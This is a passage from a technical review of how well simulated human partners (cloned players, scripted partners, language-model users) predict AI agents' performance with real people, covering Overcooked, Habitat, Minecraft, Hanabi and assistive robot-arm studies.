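The old and new programs had scored about the same with simulated people, so no amount of simulated testing would have favored the revision. Only testing by a few colleagues in headsets revealed the fault. The formal study did give the new programs one advantage, because participants practiced each task with a revised robot beforehand and had already seen how it moved. This could explain some of the difference, but probably not the Jaco's rise from 0% to 62% at scratching.

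### Helping around the house

In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) report a case in which results from simulated and real people agreed. Their software simulates furnished homes in which a robot and a person each carry objects to their proper places. The person can be controlled by a program or by someone using a keyboard and mouse. In the comparison, the robot and person had to move two objects between them. One robot had trained with a single partner that learned alongside it, and the two settled into a fixed division of labor. The other had trained with three scripted partners: two that each moved one particular object and one that moved both.

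The researchers tested both robots with ten simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar, and then with 30 people. Relative efficiency is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number the team needs, so anything above 100% means the robot saves time.

| | Single-partner robot | Three-partner robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success, simulated partners | 51% | 72% |
| Success, real people | 100% | 100% |
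| Relative efficiency, simulated partners | 106% | 102% |
| Relative efficiency, real people | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved, simulated partners | 45% | 53% |
| Share of objects the robot moved, real people | 36% | 44% |

Both in simulation and with people, the single-partner robot saved more time and the three-partner robot did more of the work. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with people, but the evidence is thin. With only two robots, the two tests would agree on any one measure by chance half the time. The efficiency gap in simulation was 4 points, with enormous variation between partners, and the difference in steps with people narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.053$). The firmest result is that both robots clearly made people faster than they were alone.

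Success rates would have led a developer to the opposite conclusion. The single-partner robot failed about half the time in simulation because it always went for the same object. If its partner wanted that object too, neither of them fetched the other one. People saw which object the robot was heading for and took the other, and they stepped aside when it needed to pass. The simulated partners couldn't adapt like this, so the robot's rigidity lowered its success rate in simulation, though people easily worked around it.

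*PARTNR* (2024) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 129 participants and written instructions such as to tidy the toys and then arrange the plants. Language models controlled both the simulated human and the robots. One robot used a large model, and the other used a smaller model fine-tuned on the large one's successful attempts. The robot with the large model completed 73% of tasks with the simulated human and 91% with real people, while the robot with the smaller model completed 70% and 92%. Both did better with real people, again because people recovered from the robot's mistakes.

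Both kinds of test also found that the robot slowed the work down. In simulation, a single agent needed about 2,500 steps per task, and adding a partner raised this to about 3,300. People needed about 3,000 steps alone, 3,400 with the smaller model and 4,300 with the large one. Two people working together needed only 2,400, so a good partner could speed up these tasks. The agreement between simulation and real users is more convincing here than in *Habitat 3.0*, because simulation correctly predicted an effect that was large and unwelcome.

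Simulation was less accurate about how much the robot contributed. The robot did about 60% of the subtasks with the simulated human, but 16% or 26% with real people, depending on the model. Simulation also understated the smaller model's speed advantage, which was 2% with the simulated human and 19% with real people. The smaller model makes decisions 8.6 times as quickly, which probably matters more when the partner is a person who keeps working while the robot decides.

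### Recent trials and the people the robots are for

A simulated test can also go wrong because the robot or the task isn't realistic, even when the person is real. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested shared control of a robot arm with 14 able-bodied people in simulation and 13 of them on a real arm. The assistant was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Whenever the person moved the joystick, the arm carried out a mixture of the two commands:

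$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{model}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{person}}$$

One version set $\alpha$ to 0, so the person took over completely. Another set it to 0.5. A third raised $\alpha$ when the two commands pointed in similar directions and lowered it when they conflicted.

The half-and-half version succeeded in 44% of attempts on the simulated arm, the same rate as people steering without help. On the real arm it succeeded in 64%, compared with 35% for people without help. The best version in simulation was the one that responded to agreement, with 75%, but on the real arm it was full takeover, with 77%. These differences may well come from the tasks, and they can't come from a faulty model of the person, because real people steered both arms. The simulated arm put cups on plates and objects in drawers, while the real one stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note that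 one simulated task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's commands, which would cancel out much of a half-and-half mixture.

They also tested the system at home with one experienced user who has quadriplegia. With assistance, the user succeeded at least as often as without it and finished the tasks faster. Tests with intended users are rare. Erickson and colleagues built their robots to care for older and disabled people, but all their participants were able-bodied and between 19 and 24 years old. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand that works as part of its user's body, recruited only people with two functioning hands and calls this a critical limitation. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) surveyed people with severe motor disabilities, their families, and medical professionals about what such an arm should do, but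 the people who tried the arm had no impairments.

When disabled people do take part, the trial often has to change. Three wheelchair users, aged 52 to 61, tried the system in *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025). The researchers dropped the time limit, offered occasional advice and replaced the full questionnaires with an interview, because the questionnaires would have been tiring. They also dropped the competing control method. These accommodations were sensible, but without a comparison the session couldn't show whether the new method was better.

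Able-bodied participants are therefore also stand-ins, possibly poor ones, for people with motor impairments. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes the control signals available to people with such impairments as low in bandwidth, noisy and tiring to produce. A healthy student using a joystick has none of these problems. Simulated pilots with added lag or noise imitate some of them, but none of the three flight studies fitted these pilots to a disabled person's recorded input.

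Users may also want something other than the highest success rate. Zhou, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants preferred to keep more control even when this made them worse at the task. The simulated pilots in the flight studies had no such preference, so those tests did not penalize a copilot for taking more control than a real user would have liked.

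## Partners trained to imitate recorded human play

Behavior cloning needs recordings of people, but not hand-written rules or a guess about what they are trying to maximize. It produced the cloned pilots in the flight studies and the human proxy in Overcooked.

Each recorded example is a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a person took in it. The model, $\pi$, gives a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts it to make this number as small as possible:

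$$\text{cross entropy}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

A model that gave every recorded action a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each action 1% would score 4.6.

### From recorded games to a finished partner

In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or use whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play together in five kitchens, for about 1,200 steps per game. They discarded games that ended early and games that scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

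The researchers randomly split each kitchen's games in half, using one half for the training partner and the other for a separate human proxy. They also split each game into two recordings, one per player. Half the games in a typical kitchen contain about 18,000 decisions, which is not much data for a neural network, so the researchers described each situation with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. The network is small and has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current situation alone.

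Carroll and colleagues trained five models on each half of the recordings, using different random seeds, and picked one model from each half by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner, because the proxy was supposed to represent the people, and a clone usually plays somewhat worse than the people it imitates. The proxy therefore reflects several of the researchers' decisions as well as the recordings.

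Those recordings are still in use. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) cloned their proxies from them with a 70/30 split, which left five games per kitchen for the proxy, and three in one kitchen. They count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. If the few people whose games trained a proxy played unusually, every study that relies on that proxy has the same bias, and running more simulated games won't reveal the bias.

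### How small errors compound

Cross entropy measures a model only in situations that people reached. When the model plays, its own actions determine what happens next. This can cause compounding error, in which an odd action leads to a situation that the recordings hardly cover, where another odd action is more likely.

Suppose a clone behaves exactly like a person except that, at each step, it has a 1% chance of blundering into a situation it can't get out of. A real player would notice the blunder and walk away. A test on recorded games would show almost nothing wrong with the clone. But in Carroll and colleagues' test games, which last 400 steps, it would get through a whole game without a blunder only 2% of the time ($0.99^{400}$), and on average it would play normally for 97 steps.

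### What the cloned cooks get wrong

Some of the Overcooked clones got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule by hand that makes a clone take a random action when it has stayed in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, this had no other important effect on how the clones played. But as they describe it, the rule depends only on position, so it would also make a clone act randomly when it had a good reason to stand still, such as waiting for the soup.

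In three of the kitchens, most clones paired with a copy of themselves did about as well as an average human player, but they did much worse in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help. In Counter Circuit, cooks do better if they pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it. Cooks need a shared plan in both kitchens, so the clones are least reliable as proxies for people where a good assistant could make a large difference.

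Clones without memory also can't adapt to a partner. Some of the agents that Carroll and colleagues tested always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned this during the game and kept clear. A clone without memory will get in the way as often at the end of a game as at the beginning, so testing with it penalizes rigid assistants too heavily, as testing with the simulated partners in *Habitat 3.0* did. A network with memory could in principle adjust, but it would have to learn how from recordings of human pairs, in which both players give way.

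A clone also can't show preferences that the recorded people didn't have. Carroll and colleagues' kitchens contain only onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added a kitchen with tomatoes, where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. A person who dislikes onions might still make tomato soup. An agent whose training partners had all settled on onion soup kept adding onions to such a person's pot, which made the soup worthless.

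To represent the missing kinds of people, Yu and colleagues give each simulated partner a private reward, $R_w=w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato and the weights $w$ are random. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward would make it the partner's best choice. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt, and it doesn't show how common each preference is. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) uses a cloned cook to stand in for people and adds scripted partners with fixed habits, such as leaving dishes all over the kitchen. Scripted partners show whether an assistant can cope with strange behavior, though real people may never behave quite that way.

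### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues made the most informative comparison of cloning with its alternatives, using Minecraft. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers trained one clone on each half and one on all 18 games. They also trained two reward-maximizing builders, named after the learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero. The PPO builder approximates the Boltzmann model. The remaining three models, called piKL, each combine one of the clones with planning.

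The table gives each model's cross entropy when predicting people, followed by the percentage of the house it finished alone.

| Model | Predicting people alone | Predicting people with a helper | After 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
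| Clone, helped games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10 | 40 | 71 |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, helped games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 25 | 80 | 95 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the best clone typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 15%. That is good for a game with more than 20,000 possible actions, although most of them are impossible at any given moment. AlphaZero typically gave it about 0.1%, and PPO about 0.0005%. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would give a cross entropy of 9.9, so PPO predicted people worse than uniform guessing. It assigned too much probability to efficient building and too little to what people actually did, which raises cross entropy sharply.

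The model that best predicted people's actions still built poorly, finishing 41% of the house in ten minutes while people finished 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its errors compounded. Another likely cause is that a clone switches between different players' plans. Suppose half of all players start with the left wall and half with the right. A model that gives each direction a probability of one half predicts as well as possible. But if it draws a new action at every step, it may set off to the left, turn around and come back, while a real player picks one wall and builds it.

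Laidlaw and colleagues found the same difference between prediction and performance when they removed one of their clones' inputs, the clone's own previous action. Without it, the best clone predicted people much worse, with a cross entropy of 2.40 instead of 1.89, but built slightly more in ten minutes, 44% instead of 41%. People often repeat what they have just done, so the previous action is a very good predictor of the next one. It probably also makes a clone more likely to continue an action that is no longer useful.

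A slow builder can distort the test of an assistant. With a clone as the builder, an assistant raised the completed share of the house from 70.8% to 79.8%. With the piKL builder, an assistant trained for it raised the share only from 90.0% to 92.6%. Each assistant built about a quarter of the house, so they seem to have been similarly active. Much of the extra gain with the clone probably came from finishing parts of the house that the clone would never have reached, and real people nearly always reach those parts by themselves.

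### Cloning combined with planning

A piKL builder looks ahead before it acts. It repeatedly tries out sequences of actions in its own copy of the game, each time choosing the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward that followed the action in the trials so far, $N(s)$ is the number of trials from this situation, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that used this action. The second term favors actions that have a high probability under the clone and that the search has seldom tried. The builder then chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one. If the clone's likely next action is useless, it earns a low reward in the trials, and the search shifts to other actions that people might plausibly take.

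The constant $c$ sets the balance. With $c=10$, the builder had built 60% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for people, and its cross entropy was 2.28. With $c=50$, cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the builder had built only 36% by then. Laidlaw and colleagues chose $c=30$, which gave a cross entropy of 1.98 and 44% of the house built.

They chose that value partly because it matched people's building speed, so the close match in the table is to some extent a result of tuning. The match still shows that a single setting can fit people's speed throughout a game with little loss in prediction accuracy. Prediction worsened more when a helper was present, with a cross entropy of 1.99 for the clone and 2.20 for piKL. A plausible reason is that the builder plans as if its partner will do nothing, while people can leave some of the work to a helper.

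Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with every model. The assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. But people tried only the assistant trained with the piKL builder based on all 18 games. Their trial supports using that builder, but it doesn't show that another human model would have produced a worse assistant for people.

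### Proxies for Hanabi players

Eighteen recordings are very few, but plain cloning still performed very poorly when Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had 147,621 for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The recordings were of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero. The games came from hanab.live, a website whose players follow documented conventions for what each hint means. About two thirds of the games had two players and the rest had three.

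The recorded three-player teams averaged 22.9 points, and none scored zero. Clones of these players scored zero in 71% of games with copies of themselves. Two-player clones, which had more than twice as many games to learn from, scored zero in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the network. Compounding error is especially damaging in Hanabi because a misunderstood hint can cause a wrong play, and three wrong plays reduce the team's score to zero.

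Dizdarević and colleagues repaired the clones with further training. Copies of the model played together and learned to score more points, while a penalty kept them close to the original clone. Training minimized

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}}+\lambda\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a)}$$

where $L_{\text{score}}$ is lower for play that earns more points. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the proxy neglects actions that the clone would take. To find out what the penalty does, the researchers varied its weight, $\lambda$, for one two-player clone that matched people's moves 67% of the time.

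| $\lambda$ | Matches people's moves | Zero scores in 5,000 games | Perfect scores in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 143 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 0 | 1,351 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 0 | 1,821 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 113 | 1,166 |

Without the penalty, the model stopped playing like a person and developed its own conventions. It never scored zero with a copy of itself, but its conventions made it coordinate badly with the original clone. A very strong penalty preserved the clone's weaknesses along with its habits. As with piKL, a small loss in predictive accuracy brought a large gain in reliability. The four final proxies, two for each team size, use penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.3 and score zero in fewer than 1 in 200 games.

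The evidence that the proxies resemble people comes from recorded games. On games kept out of training, the two-player proxies matched the human move 63% of the time and the three-player proxies 44%, compared with 67% and 51% for the clones. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. They cooperated well with the original clones, which suggests that they had kept the same conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues leave live games between the proxies and people to future work. Live games matter because a new partner can create situations that rarely arise between two experienced players from the same website. Even if the proxies play well with people, they will represent players who know these conventions, and beginners would play very differently.

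Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train against them. A developer registers an evaluation in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The proxies' training data is also private, apart from 3,079 games released for developing new agents. The secrecy probably makes a real difference, since an agent trained with a clone of the full two-player data averaged 22.6 points with the proxies, while one trained the same way with a clone of the released games averaged 19.4. But outsiders can check the proxies for faults like those of the Overcooked clones only by watching them play.

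## Cooperative games: the same agents with imitated and real partners

A proxy is useful to a developer if agents that do well with it also do well with people. Much of the evidence comes from the game Overcooked, where several teams have compared agents by pairing them first with a model trained to imitate human players and then with real players.

### The first comparison in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues trained cooking agents in three ways. The self-play agent practiced with copies of itself. In population-based training, three agents practiced with one another, and the program repeatedly replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. The third kind of agent practiced with a clone of recorded players. The self-play and population agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with but much worse with the human proxy. The clone-trained agent did better with the proxy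 than either of them and came closer to the benchmark, an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning by practice. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well with it, but one given the other clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Both clones came from recordings of the same group of players, so even a small error in the model of a partner can ruin a plan. The loops arose partly because both players always took their most likely action and so never broke the pattern by chance.

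In the human trial, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learned agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher on average than the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and the population agent ($p<0.01$). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its best results came in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where teams of a person and this agent outscored pairs of people. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the clones play poorly.

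The clone-trained agent ranked first with people as well as with the proxy, but its lead was smaller with people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the other two agents, which the proxy could not do. The clone-trained agent needed less of this adaptation, so it gained less from it.

After the trial with people, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but they didn't repeat the trial. The published scores with the proxy and with people therefore come from slightly different agents, so readers can't use them to check whether the agents scored as well with people as with the proxy.

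The researchers also removed 41 games after inspecting the recordings. In many games, people had ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant ($p=0.06$). Removing them is defensible if the aim is to measure cooperation. But the researchers had also discarded the worst human games before training the proxy, so the tests with imitated partners and with real ones both leave out difficult partners, who would certainly be among a released product's users.

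### Using a proxy to choose agents for a trial

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested their agents with a proxy and two groups of artificial partners, then used the results to decide which agents to test with people.

Their method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 agents that each learn by self-play from a different random start. The developer keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained snapshot of each, and the final agent practices with all 96. Agents that learn separately settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the snapshots add different levels of skill. The method uses no recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues needed them only for the proxy and for a rival agent trained with a clone, as in the earlier study.

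With the proxy, the co-play agent delivered more soups than the clone-trained, population and self-play agents. It averaged 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained without the earlier snapshots averaged 4.7. The clone-trained agent also delivered more than the self-play agent.

In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. In the table, $t$ is the difference in soups delivered divided by its standard error, so a larger value means stronger evidence of a difference.

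| Comparison | Soups delivered with people | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Co-play over clone-trained | $t=7.8$, $p<0.001$ | co-play, $p=0.047$ |
| Co-play over population | $t=8.2$, $p<0.001$ | co-play, $p=0.011$ |
| Co-play over self-play | $t=12.3$, $p<0.001$ | co-play, $p<0.001$ |
| Co-play with snapshots over without | $t=14.4$, $p<0.001$ | with snapshots, $p=0.003$ |
| Clone-trained and population | no significant difference | clone-trained, $p=0.003$ |

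People also delivered more soups with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent ($t=4.5$, $p<0.001$). The same agent therefore scored highest with both the proxy and people, and the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent with both. Absolute scores can't be compared between the two settings, because games lasted 540 steps with the proxy and 300 with people.

This is better evidence for the proxy than the 2019 result. In that study, the agent that won with the proxy had trained with a very similar clone, which gave it some advantage. Here the clone-trained agent had the same advantage but lost to an agent that had never trained with an imitation of a person. Strouse and colleagues also had people play with the version without snapshots, which had already done much worse with the proxy. Without this step, they couldn't have known whether the proxy had led them to reject a good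 agent.

The last row of the table shows the limits of a test that only counts soups. People delivered about as many soups with the population agent as with the clone-trained agent, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained one. They also preferred the co-play agent to the clone-trained one, but this preference was only just significant, despite strong evidence that the co-play agent delivered more soups. In their comments, participants praised partners that moved around them and complained about partners that were chaotic or got stuck until the participant moved. The proxy interacts with the agents but doesn't judge them, so testing with it can't measure such preferences.

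Some behavior can still be measured without asking anyone. In kitchens with two pots, people used both almost equally, with a difference of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means always using the same pot. The co-play agent's difference was 0.11, while the other agents strongly favored one pot. A developer could also measure this in simulated games, but the result would be only a hint about which partner people will like.

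### The Minecraft assistants

In both Overcooked studies, people always played with an agent, so the trials show which agent is better but not whether people gain from having one. The Minecraft trial included people building alone, which makes it possible to check whether an agent that helps or hinders simulated people has the same effect on real ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared two main ways of training an assistant. The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 games in which a cloned builder worked alone. These data left out the blueprint, so the network had to guess the builder's next action from the blocks already in place. It then trained on recordings of an experienced player helping someone else build. The assistance-game assistant learned by playing with the piKL builder, the cloned builder that plans ahead. This assistant estimates which block belongs in each position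 and what the builder will do next, and uses these estimates to search for helpful actions.

The table shows how many blocks the simulated builder placed or broke, how much of the house the assistant built, and how helpful people found each assistant on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Simulated builder's actions | Share built by assistant | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – | – |
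| Imitation-trained assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Assistance-game assistant | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human helper | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human trial, 16 participants each built one house five times. The first round was for practice. In the other four, they built once alone, once with each of the two assistants, and once with the human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which helper they had.

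The ranking of the two assistants transferred from simulation to real users, who rated the assistance-game assistant as more helpful. The sign of its effect also transferred, since people needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone ($p<0.05$, one-sided test). The imitation-trained assistant saved the simulated builder 4 actions out of 245, which is within the margin of error, and participants described it as no help at all. But this was an easy test of the simulator, because the two assistants differed by 62 actions in simulation, and even a fairly inaccurate model of people would probably have ranked them correctly.

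Tests with the simulated builder could not have predicted how people would rate the assistant. The assistant reduced the builder's work by 27%, but people rated it near the middle of the scale and below the human expert.

Laidlaw and colleagues relied only on simulation to choose the assistant's learning algorithm, as they had when choosing among the eight simulated builders. A cloned builder needed 200 actions alone, 191 with the best assistant trained by PPO, and 158 with an assistant trained by their own algorithm, AssistanceZero. The gap between the two assistants is also wide, so the choice was probably right, but no participant played with a PPO assistant.

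### Two trials from 2026

More recent Overcooked studies compare more agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied training partners by making certain situations costly. In its simplest form, the partner's reward is

$$\tilde r=r-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in B]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $B$ is the set of blocked situations. The last factor is 1 if the partner has entered a blocked situation and 0 if it hasn't, so entering one costs $\alpha$ points. In practice, situations close to a blocked one also cost something. If the blocked situation is standing in a particular passage, the partner learns to take another route. The main agent earns the ordinary reward and practices both with copies of itself and with these partners.

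Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents in five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens, both with a human proxy and with people. People also bumped into it least often per soup delivered and gave it the best ratings for coordination.

The ranking below first place may be less stable. Kang and colleagues also tested each agent in cross-play, with partners trained by the same method from a different random start. The table compares the average cross-play score over the five kitchens with the number of deliveries per game with people.

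| Agent | Cross-play score | Deliveries in games with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA (partners from a generative model) | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T (partners that sometimes act at random) | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP (a population rewarded for variety) | 108 | 2.1 |

Co-play is well ahead of E3T and MEP in cross-play but well behind them in deliveries with people. The deliveries are probably the agent's alone and not the whole team's, so they show that the agents divided the work differently, but not that people scored less with co-play. In games with E3T, the same data show 2.6 deliveries and 7.3 ingredients put into pots. If a soup takes three ingredients, as in the original game, that is enough for only 2.4 soups, so someone else, presumably the human, must have added ingredients. The co-play agent put in 7.9 ingredients,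 more than E3T did, so it may have filled pots while its partner served the soup.

The cross-play scores also raise doubts about some of the competitors. In Asymmetric Advantages, MEP scored 64 and ordinary self-play scored 499. A method designed to improve on self-play shouldn't do so much worse in an easy kitchen, so this version may have been poorly trained. The co-play agent had 30 training partners here instead of 96, while Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each kitchen. Agreement between the proxy and people is less convincing when a new method beats weak competitors, because almost any partner would have revealed the difference.

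Zhang and colleagues trained their agent with varied partners in thousands of automatically generated kitchens, but never in the five standard ones. Paired with a human proxy in those five, it still outscored its competitors, most of which had trained there. Then 73 people played with six agents in two of the kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the new agent again scored highest. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Clones play poorly in Counter Circuit, so the agreement between proxy and human results there is some evidence that a weak player can still serve as a test partner when the question is only which agent is best.

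### Does Overcooked test cooperation?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, object that the original game mostly tests how agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Two agents that learn separately may follow the same plan with slightly different timing or routes. When they play together, each ends up in situations it never met in training and may stop acting sensibly, even though their plans don't conflict.

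A small guessing game illustrates this. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one with an even number and one with an odd number, and the animal determines which bulb lights up. The other player, Bob, has to name the animal. He can always succeed by checking whether the number is even or odd, whichever button Alice pressed, so the players don't need a shared convention. Pairs trained by self-play still fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned only about the buttons his own Alice used. A Bob who trains with a randomly acting Alice sees every bulb and gets a perfect score with all the Alices.

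To find out whether Overcooked is similar, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents. They let every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued to train only with itself, but started its games from randomly chosen saved situations. They repeated this ten times. This let the agents become familiar with situations that other agents create without developing conventions together. In two kitchens, scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners were almost the same even with ordinary starts. The table gives the scores in the other three, with ordinary starts and then with varied starts.

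| Kitchen | With own training partner | With unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 → 269 | 96 → 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 → 200 | 138 → 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 → 184 | 59 → 140 |

Familiarity with more situations helped a great deal. It removed nearly the whole gap in Forced Coordination, but about 40% remained in Counter Circuit and about 60% in Coordination Ring, where scores with the agents' own partners also rose. Gessler and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they describe the gap as nearly closed in all kitchens.

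The objection offers another possible explanation of why proxies agree with people. A proxy might pick the right agent by creating unfamiliar situations, without resembling a person. The 2021 study contains evidence for this. Strouse and colleagues tested four versions of co-play with the proxy, with a varied group of self-play agents, and with untrained agents, which act almost at random. These are the average numbers of soups per game.

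| Training partners | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With snapshots | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| With snapshots and varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| With varied networks, no snapshots | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| No snapshots | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

The versions rank in the same order in all three columns. A developer who had tested them only with an untrained network would have chosen the same version as with the proxy, and tests with people would have confirmed the choice. Recordings of people therefore did not improve this decision. The two versions with snapshots had practiced with untrained partners, so their lead in the last column is unsurprising, but the other two had not, and their order is also the same.

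Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results, that a clone might be a good training partner only because it behaves more randomly than a self-play agent. Their best counterargument is that the planner did badly with the proxy when it expected its partner to play perfectly, even though it works out a new plan in every situation and so finds none unfamiliar. Much of the loss seemed to come from expecting the partner to move faster than it did. An accurate model of the partner can therefore matter even when an agent can handle every situation. The evidence from Gessler and colleagues is also incomplete, because they didn't test the agents trained with varied starts on people.

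They did play informally with the agents that the 2019 study released, including clone-trained ones. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again. People playing efficiently rarely have a reason to scatter plates, so a clone of good players would probably seldom expose this fault.

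OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where the recipe changes, each cook sees only part of the room, and often only one cook can see which soup to make. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, but pressing it loses a few points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners don't understand. In the simpler of these kitchens, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar ones. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17.

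A proxy for such a kitchen would have to give and interpret signals as people do, which is a much harder test of how closely it resembles them. Gessler and colleagues tested agents only with other agents, so their results don't show whether a cloned cook could do this. Hanabi proxies need a similar ability. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier Hanabi agents that gave the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, a code that no person would immediately understand. Dizdarević and colleagues built Hanabi proxies that should expose such a code, but these haven't yet been tested in live games with people.

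## Language models playing the user

Developers of chat assistants usually have a language model play the user, because a chat user can write anything, whereas a cook in Overcooked chooses among six actions.

The simulation starts with a task description that only the user model receives, such as a math problem the person can't solve or the contents of an email they want to send. The user model writes a message, the assistant replies, and they take turns until the user model ends the conversation or reaches a limit. A judge, or rater, then scores the assistant. In *SimulatorArena*, the user's message at turn $t$ is a random draw:

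$$y_u^{t}\sim\pi_u(\cdot\mid I_u,S_u,H_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the user model, $I_u$ is what the user knows, $S_u$ is how the user writes, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees the conversation and its own information, $I_a$, but not $I_u$.

If the assistant had $I_u$, or if the user model put all of it in the first message, the assistant could write the email without asking any questions, and the test would not measure how well it finds out what someone wants.

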